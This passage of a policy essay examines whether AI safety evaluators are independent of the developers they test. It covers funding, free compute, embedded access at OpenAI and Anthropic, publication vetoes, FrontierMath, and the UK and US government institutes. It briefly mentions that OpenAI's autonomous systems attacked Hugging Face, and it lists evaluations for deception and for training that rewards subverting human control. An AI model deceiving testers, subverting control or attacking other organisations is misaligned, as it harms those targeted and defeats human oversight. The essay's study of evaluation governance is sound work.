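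Anthropic's own test, set out a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may well pass. Its yearly sales are tens of billions of dollars, so $200 million would be less than 1% of them, and it has many other clients who would be unhappy to learn that it had hidden a danger. It also has a similar commercial deal with OpenAI, which TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000-employee training program* dates to eight days before Anthropic's, so it could lose one AI partner and still have another. But Anthropic may matter far more to Faculty, and to the managers whose careers depend on the project, than to Accenture.

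A long commitment could reduce the pressure. If Anthropic were bound to keep Accenture for five years, Accenture could not lose the evaluation work over an adverse first-year report until the sixth year, when different people might be making the decision. The companies have described the five years as an expectation, which is weaker than a guarantee. There is also reason to be careful about very long commitments, because Mählmann found that ratings became more generous in longer relationships.

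No report from the Accenture team yet shows how it handles an unwelcome finding. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with METR, which takes no money from Anthropic but whose staff have similar access to the Accenture team's. If METR and the Accenture team assess the same model and publish their reports, readers will be able to make a small comparison between an evaluator that the developer pays and one that it doesn't.

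### The industry's case for choosing its own assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, says developers should engage outside assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results. It argues that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and that few people understand both AI and fields such as biosecurity. A developer also has to be sure that assessors will protect what they see, especially if they get a version of the model with weaker safeguards. An assessor chosen at random might waste weeks of the developer's time or leak something dangerous.

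The strength of this argument depends on the purpose of the assessment. The Forum lists three purposes: to confirm a developer's own findings, to test a model by independent methods, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. A company that hires a virologist to help design a test will use the advice itself, so it has strong reason to choose a good one. But a company that wants to reassure the public that its findings are correct benefits from a lenient assessor, so readers have more reason to care who chose the assessor.

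A regulator could also address the concerns about skill and security without letting the developer choose its assessor, by checking assessors' qualifications and security in advance and assigning one from the approved list. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a developer should be able to object to an assigned evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not to choose its own. Under their proposal, a pooled fund would pay for the evaluations.

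Such a system needs to be required by law, because otherwise a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to be tested. While assessment is voluntary, developers may agree to it only if they can choose the evaluator. The argument for letting them choose will be much weaker in Illinois in 2028, when annual audits become compulsory. The state's law requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but doesn't name a body to approve them.

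## Is refusing company money enough to make an AI evaluator independent?

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it should have little trouble meeting a requirement for financial independence like the one in Illinois. But it still depends on the companies for access to their models, free computing and often permission to publish what it learns. Some of its funding comes from early investors in Anthropic, and some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Refusing fees removes the large loss of income that the invented auditor faced for an honest report, but it leaves these other ties in place.

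### What the evaluators' own rules allow

Three evaluators that publish their rules draw the line in different places.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Refuses | Allows if disclosed; no paid evaluations so far | Generally asks for a market rate |
| Gifts or investment from developers | Refuses | Allows gifts if disclosed | Refuses from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
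| Gifts from developers' staff | Refuses | Accepts, and publishes the share | Not in its published norms |
| Free computing | Uses it for evaluations, research and engineering | Accepts it, and discloses it in the research | Not in its published norms |
| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest | Must stay out of the evaluation if the interest is significant | Must stay out of the evaluation |

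METR refuses donations from frontier developers' employees and donations made "at the direction of" those employees. Otherwise, a rich employee could give through a donor-advised fund, and only the fund's name would appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's test for conflicts that it can't remove. Staff write down the full details of each potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is close to the accountants' definition of independence in appearance, except that the evaluator's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction.

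Apollo Research defends charging for its work in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, at least until the field develops better arrangements. It won't accept payment that depends on the result. It also refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, which is probably the more useful rule, because a developer could use a grant or investment to reward a lenient evaluator without changing the fee. That rule doesn't clearly cover a developer that buys Apollo Research's monitoring product, Watcher, since a sale is neither a grant nor an investment.

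The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set a common minimum standard, called AEF-1. One of its requirements, according to Transluce, is that evaluators publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. This makes it possible to compare evaluators, but they can still decide much of what their policies allow. For example, Transluce designed its policy to meet the requirement, but it accepts gifts that METR would return.

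### Gifts from developers' staff

Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all of it unrestricted. Unlike a company paying a fee, these donors have no contract to cancel, and they may want tougher scrutiny of their employer than its managers do. But much of their wealth may be in their employer's shares, and Transluce's director would know which reports might upset them.

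The larger problem may be the imbalance in funding from the two companies' staff. Transluce is about to assess OpenAI's safety tests, and it received more than five times as much from the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, as from OpenAI's own. If its report is harsh, OpenAI's defenders can point to the money from Anthropic's staff, just as Google once pointed to Oracle's funding of a critic. Transluce's policy already requires it to disclose, with its findings on a system, any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the staff of either.

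The published percentages also depend on who counts as a developer employee. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who had recently left Anthropic and kept their shares would count as an ordinary donor, so the proportion of money linked to developers could exceed 38%. METR's rule similarly covers current employees but not former employees or investors.

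### Free computing

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell. The free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if METR resold them, though it could not honestly do so. Gyges thinks refusing cash while accepting tokens may be ethically reasonable but does not amount to independence.

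The strength of this objection depends on what the tokens are for. If Anthropic provides the computing METR needs to test an Anthropic model, METR gains little except the ability to do the test. If METR uses the tokens for its general research, they replace money that it would have to raise from donors. METR uses them for both. It doesn't say what they are worth, but a theft of its credits gives some indication. The thief took $600,000 of credits in three weeks, which would be about $10 million over a year, or three-quarters of METR's income in 2024. METR's own use could be much lower or higher.

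Free tokens are also unusually easy for a company to give, because they cost it less to supply than METR would pay to buy them. Anthropic's test is that an evaluator should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile with a large free supply of tokens for research. METR could solve most of the problem by publishing the value of the tokens each company provides, as Transluce does for gifts from staff, and by paying for the tokens it uses in unrelated research.

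### What OpenAI's evaluators agreed to

An evaluator can buy computing elsewhere, but it depends on AI companies for access to their systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for such access. Most outside testing used to happen just before release, on the finished model. According to Apollo Research, such tests could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

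On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms show what an evaluator can give up even if it receives no fee.

Transluce is taking no payment for its assessment at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know who is handling its secrets, but this arrangement lets OpenAI decide whether its own inspectors have a conflict, and it could use the same power to keep out a stern critic.

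Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because under METR's first non-disclosure agreements a refusal could stay private, so the company faced no consequences for it. Transluce hasn't made the same explicit promise about staff whom OpenAI rejects, though it will document the conditions it worked under.

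The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about the model or models it will be able to test that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of these deceived its testers far more often than any released model, Transluce could not tell the public, even though the danger from such models during internal use is a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value.

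Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Its norms suggest it would normally charge for such work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what the team will examine, including whether training rewards a model for subverting human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

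*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a rule about what Apollo Research may publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo Research may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company block publication of damaging claims that Apollo Research cannot establish another way.

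NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contact Apollo Research, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Few employees with a complaint about their managers would go ahead on those terms.

OpenAI also influences the agenda. It chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use as the subject for this phase. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the agreement specifies the run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for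 more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an evaluator has an unusually strong reason to please the company it evaluates if that company may one day want to buy it, even if the evaluator earns nothing from the evaluation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. None could read employees' Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

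Both descriptions can be true, since an evaluator may see very sensitive material in one area and have no access to others. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise but are still welcome, because OpenAI held them voluntarily. For the same reason, nobody can force OpenAI to continue them. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details, and Transluce will be negotiating them at about the time it writes its first report.

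### METR inside Anthropic

METR's terms with Anthropic changed within a few months, though no money was involved at any stage. In October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but did not change their conclusions.

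The veto is still a problem because it affects what readers can infer from the reviews they see. If a company lets nine favourable reviews through and blocks one unfavourable review, the public sees only favourable reviews, and each can truthfully include a statement that the company removed nothing from it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team now had employee-like access and would publish its own results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

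Three weeks later METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

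Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a company doubled its pace, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see how much is missing but not what it would have told them.

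Gyges, writing before these reports appeared, thinks no such arrangement can make METR a real check on Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes. Gyges calls the comparison with bank supervision a "malicious lie". The accusation of malice goes well beyond the evidence, but Gyges is right about the difference in power. METR has better publishing rights than it had in August only because Anthropic agreed to them.

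### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about company money in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI published in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

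In January 2025 someone complained on the forum LessWrong that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

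No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and Epoch AI held back a set of problems to check for this. But for a month OpenAI had been publicising a striking score on a test it had paid for and could read, and most people who repeated the score didn't know that. A company that had merely bought a copy of an existing test would have raised much the same suspicion, so the payment was only part of the problem. The secrecy did at least as much damage, because by the time Epoch AI explained the safeguards, it seemed to have something to hide.

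Epoch AI later published a result that was awkward for its client. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and found that the model solved only about 10% of the problems. Epoch noted that the comparison with OpenAI's earlier run was imperfect, because Epoch had used a newer set of problems and OpenAI might have used more computing.

Epoch AI now publicly lists its work for OpenAI, including two FrontierMath projects in 2026, and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Some of the later work on FrontierMath was funded by others, including Coefficient Giving, which paid $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences, which supported a pilot of a new version made up of unsolved problems. The commitment to disclose access is the more important change, because a ban on company money would not have required Epoch AI to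 reveal who could see the benchmark's answers.

### Donors, friends and former colleagues

Under METR's rules, an Anthropic engineer with $1 million in shares can't give it $100, but an early investor with a stake worth a thousand times as much can give it millions. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. An investor may stand to lose far more than an employee from a damaging report, although METR could defend the distinction on the ground that employees answer to the company's managers and investors don't.

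Gyges also traces indirect ties between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient once supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also received $10 million through a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, it would show only that Coefficient wanted to support METR, not that it asked for anything in return.

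The social ties are less speculative, because METR disclosed them. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat. An evaluator may find it harder to accuse a company of carelessness when they share a workplace with the person responsible. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and that the same should apply to the accountant's managers.

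Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, directs the broadest version of the criticism at the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published an open letter calling on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He mapped connections between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and these members, and found the same names at several organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and directed an AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

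Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, where investors in BP and Shell fund a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which starts an inspector called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would distrust the inspector, even with a charity in the middle. The comparison is effective, but it leaves out why the donors give. Many of the people who fund AI evaluation, including some who invested in Anthropic, do so because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. A better parallel would be oil investors who thought their companies might end civilisation and paid people to look for evidence of it.

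Bak-Coleman's map shows links but doesn't show how the people involved behaved. A small field will always have many links, and a chart of every honest professional connection in cancer research would look just as tangled. The map is useful because it shows how few of these links the evaluators' rules on fees and gifts would cover.

### Charity, recusal and scarce skills

One reply Bak-Coleman expects is that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the donors' personal profit, but the charity's grants still depend on the value of the shares, so its grantees benefit when the company does well.

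Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in a developer's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $50 million, of which an evaluator gets $1 million. If the evaluator's report lowers the developer's share price by 10%, the foundation has $5 million less to give, and the evaluator's proportional share of that cut is $100,000. Very few reports would lower the price that much, so the evaluator's financial motive to go easy on the developer is weak. The evaluator would have more reason to worry about what the foundation's leaders think of the report, and moving the shares into a charity doesn't help with that.

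Another reply is that conflicted individuals can step aside. Transluce applies this rule to staff and board members who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one, including through a spouse. Recusal works well for someone who owns shares, because the organisation can identify that person and choose somebody else, but it works badly for friendships, which nobody registers. It also can't help when the whole organisation shares the tie. For example, if METR recused everyone who worked in the same building as AI company staff, it might have nobody left to do the assessment.

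The most practical defence of these ties is that evaluators usually acquire them while learning the job. Few people know how to search a frontier model for hidden behaviour, and most of them learned it at the developers or at organisations with the same donors. An evaluator staffed only by people without such connections might be independent but fail to find such behaviour. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point in comments reported by EconoTimes, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are a particularly good answer to Bak-Coleman, because a reader who can rerun a test doesn't have to worry about the tester's personal ties. Embedded work offers few such tests, since the evidence mostly stays inside the company.

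### What a record of adverse findings can prove

Evaluators' best defence would be a history of publishing findings that companies did not want to hear, and they have some examples. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its estimate of Anthropic's pace, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

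*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the same Anthropic report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and allowed that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Nobody without access could have discovered this, and METR published it while its staff depended on Anthropic for further access.

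Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that in February 2026 the firm declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo earns its income from evaluations, yet it passed up the chance to give the model an easy favourable assessment.

Suppose an independent evaluator would publish something unwelcome in three reports out of ten, and a compromised one in one out of ten. A reader who starts out 50% confident that an evaluator is independent should become 75% confident after one unwelcome report, or about 22% confident after five reports in a row with nothing unwelcome. These numbers assume that compromised evaluators rarely criticise anyone. If a company tolerates criticism on minor points, a compromised evaluator may publish as much of it as an independent one, in which case that criticism is not evidence of independence.

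A finding is therefore better evidence of independence when it goes against the company's interests. METR's headline result is weak evidence because it supported an argument Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already making. In September he had named AI's growing role in building AI as a leading concern and argued that the industry should slow down, and METR then reported that Anthropic was moving twice as fast. The criticism of the August wording is better evidence, because it suggests that Anthropic gave the public a more comforting picture than its own staff had. But that dispute was about emphasis, and METR accepted Anthropic's central claim that the risk was low.

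It also helps to know what an evaluator found but did not publish. METR has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its early 2026 risk report, so a count of its published criticisms understates what its staff saw. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive both the full and public versions of Transluce's report. The committee could say whether the public version gives a fair impression, but readers would have to trust the committee.

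Delayed publication can also weaken the record. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could otherwise use. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, a serious failure can look like a success. An evaluator that wants credit for finding problems needs to publish the original result next to the corrected one.

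The most informative evidence will be how companies treat evaluators after a damaging report. A company that ends or narrows an evaluator's access within months of such a report, while renewing access for evaluators that reported nothing damaging, is choosing its critics whether or not it pays them. Over time, the evaluators that kept their access would be the gentler ones, and their good relations with the company would look like a sign that there was little to criticise. METR's next assessment at Anthropic and the terms Transluce gets from OpenAI in 2027 will be early tests of this.

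## Does government money make an overseer independent?

A government evaluator has no donors and sells nothing to AI companies, so it can't lose a grant or a client over a harsh report. But politicians set its budget and priorities, and both have changed a good deal in Britain and the United States since 2025.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is also responsible for helping Britain's AI industry grow. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did. The same plan more than doubles the yearly budget of ARIA, the research funding agency, to £400 million.

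A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million, without giving a period. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, that would be £40 million a year, an increase of two-thirds. Several alarming AI incidents had happened since the previous year, and a year with fewer incidents could bring a cut.

Public money has given the AI Security Institute resources that few nonprofits can match. According to *The Alignment Project*, a web page about its grants, the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, about three times METR's whole workforce. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well under half of METR's top rate. Its staff can also get security clearance and work with classified information about weapons, which helps them judge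 whether a model could help someone build one.

Government funding has not given the AI Security Institute legal powers. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get them, a minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records another minister repeating this in April 2026, when asked about compulsory independent assessments of dangerous systems. That minister said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform the government.

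The institute therefore tests what companies and the American government let it test. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a minister said the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Another peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen, a restriction that a larger budget would not have helped the institute overcome.

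Ministers can also change what the institute examines. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told Chi Onwurah's committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence. A test of recruitment software for age bias now fits the government's priorities poorly, just as it did the donors' request for benchmarks.

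Being close to ministers makes them more likely to hear the institute's warnings. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That month the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. An institute inside a ministry answers to the minister first, even when Parliament wants to check whether the minister heeds its warnings.

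### The American centre

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the Commerce Department called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre got its third name, which includes "Super Intelligence", in 2026.

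The centre is a very small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members of Congress wrote in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research, of which $10 million was for the centre. In June 2026, NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) included a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, although the request for NIST's laboratory programmes overall was about 14% lower than the year before. The stated purpose was to speed up AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's dominance over foreign competitors. An evaluator funded for that purpose would face an awkward choice if it found a serious fault in a leading American model. In November the Associated Press still reported the old allocation.

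The centre's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the government fired a new director within days and then chose Chris Fall, who resigned three months later, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. Kratsios had told Congress in January that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

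OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The company may want a stronger inspector, and it may also prefer a federal body without legal powers to having a different audit law in every state.

No law establishes the centre, so a Commerce Secretary can easily reorganise it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still decide each year how much money it receives, because an authorisation in the American system only permits spending.

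A centre with $10 million has to rely on others for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a test of models' risks in chemistry through a partnership with the centre. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. If officials use the test on Meta's models, they will have to ask who could see the answers, as readers of FrontierMath scores must.

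### Why taxpayers might pay for tests

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) give an economic reason for public funding. Tests become less useful as models improve, because a question that every model can answer no longer distinguishes between them. Writing replacements requires scarce experts, and harder questions cost more.

In their model, investing I in a test produces a value V for society. Society does best when I maximises V − cost, but a private producer keeps only a share of the value, α, so it maximises αV − cost. Suppose that spending $I million produces $20√I million of value. The next dollar then adds 10/√I dollars of value, so society should keep spending until that equals 1, at $100 million. A company that keeps a fifth of the value gains only 2/√I dollars from its next dollar and stops at $4 million.

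The example exaggerates the gap if private producers can sell their tests for most of the tests' value. It also doesn't show that officials would choose the right tests. Esposito and Zhang want independent governance as well as public money.

### Company money in a public fund

The British institute also distributes money from outside funders, including AI companies. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and equal to about 9% of the institute's own yearly budget, though the money goes to outside researchers.

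The AI Security Institute tests the models of companies that support its grant programme. It tries to keep the grants separate from the donors by reviewing applications in several steps. Staff called research sponsors review the first applications and help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The sponsors then withdraw, to avoid what the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) calls "advocacy bias". A separate panel assesses the full proposals, and a selection board decides. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

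OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could get money. The timing supports this, since it is hard to steer a competition after the experts have reviewed the entries. The defence would be weaker if a company hoped to be asked for money again and made its preferences known before the next round.

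The rules are looser for the coalition as a whole. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Limits on publication also depend on the funder. The institute did not say who funded each project when it announced the grants, so readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic, for example, used its right to score applications.

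The project's advisers have ties too. The AI Security Institute says they guide the project's research focus. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant in the first round. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the project's website lists only Kolter's university post. The institute considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, and nothing suggests that either adviser helped choose the winners. Still, this government programme has the kind of ties that critics of privately funded evaluators complain about.

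Public grants can be as unreliable as private ones. When the institute announced the winners, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

A new state laboratory will depend more heavily on companies. The government has promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and won't judge the companies, so the conflict of interest is milder. But the government will have a reason to stay on good terms with two firms whose models another part of government tests.

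### Evaluators with government clients

Governments also buy work from independent evaluators, including METR and Epoch AI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists such contracts as one of four ways to develop tests, alongside work by governments themselves, grants to third parties and work by AI companies.

A government that wants to know whether a company's model is dangerous has little reason to punish an evaluator for finding out. It has more reason to punish one that tests the government's own systems, as Eticas did in its unreleased welfare audit.

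### Who supplies the money and who controls it

Who pays an inspector matters less if the payer can't decide how much the inspector gets or who does the inspecting. In Gujarat's old system, the plants decided both. Some American regulators are also funded largely by the companies they regulate, but those companies have much less control over either decision.

| Inspector | Who supplies the money | Who decides the amount | Who chooses the inspector |
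|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Ministers | The institute |
| US centre for AI testing | Taxpayers | Congress | The centre |
| US drug reviewers | Drug companies and taxpayers | Congress, after the regulator negotiates with the industry | The regulator |
| US nuclear inspectors | Mostly the companies that hold licences | Congress | The regulator |

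### Drug reviewers

Until 1992 American taxpayers paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and a review often took more than two years. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay a fee for each application, about $4.7 million for a typical new drug in the 2026 financial year, plus yearly fees for medicines already on sale. In return the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a deadline, usually ten months for an ordinary new drug and six for an urgent one. These fees, together with those charged under later laws for generic and other medicines, pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

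A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and it can't take its application to a friendlier regulator in the same country. Congress also requires the FDA to keep spending a minimum amount of tax money on reviews, so that fees add to that money instead of replacing it.

The industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its deadlines and other commitments with the companies, knowing that its reviewers' salaries depend on reaching an agreement that Congress will pass. Fees can also affect what the FDA works on. For the first ten years, it could use them to hire more people to review new drugs, but not to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

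In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

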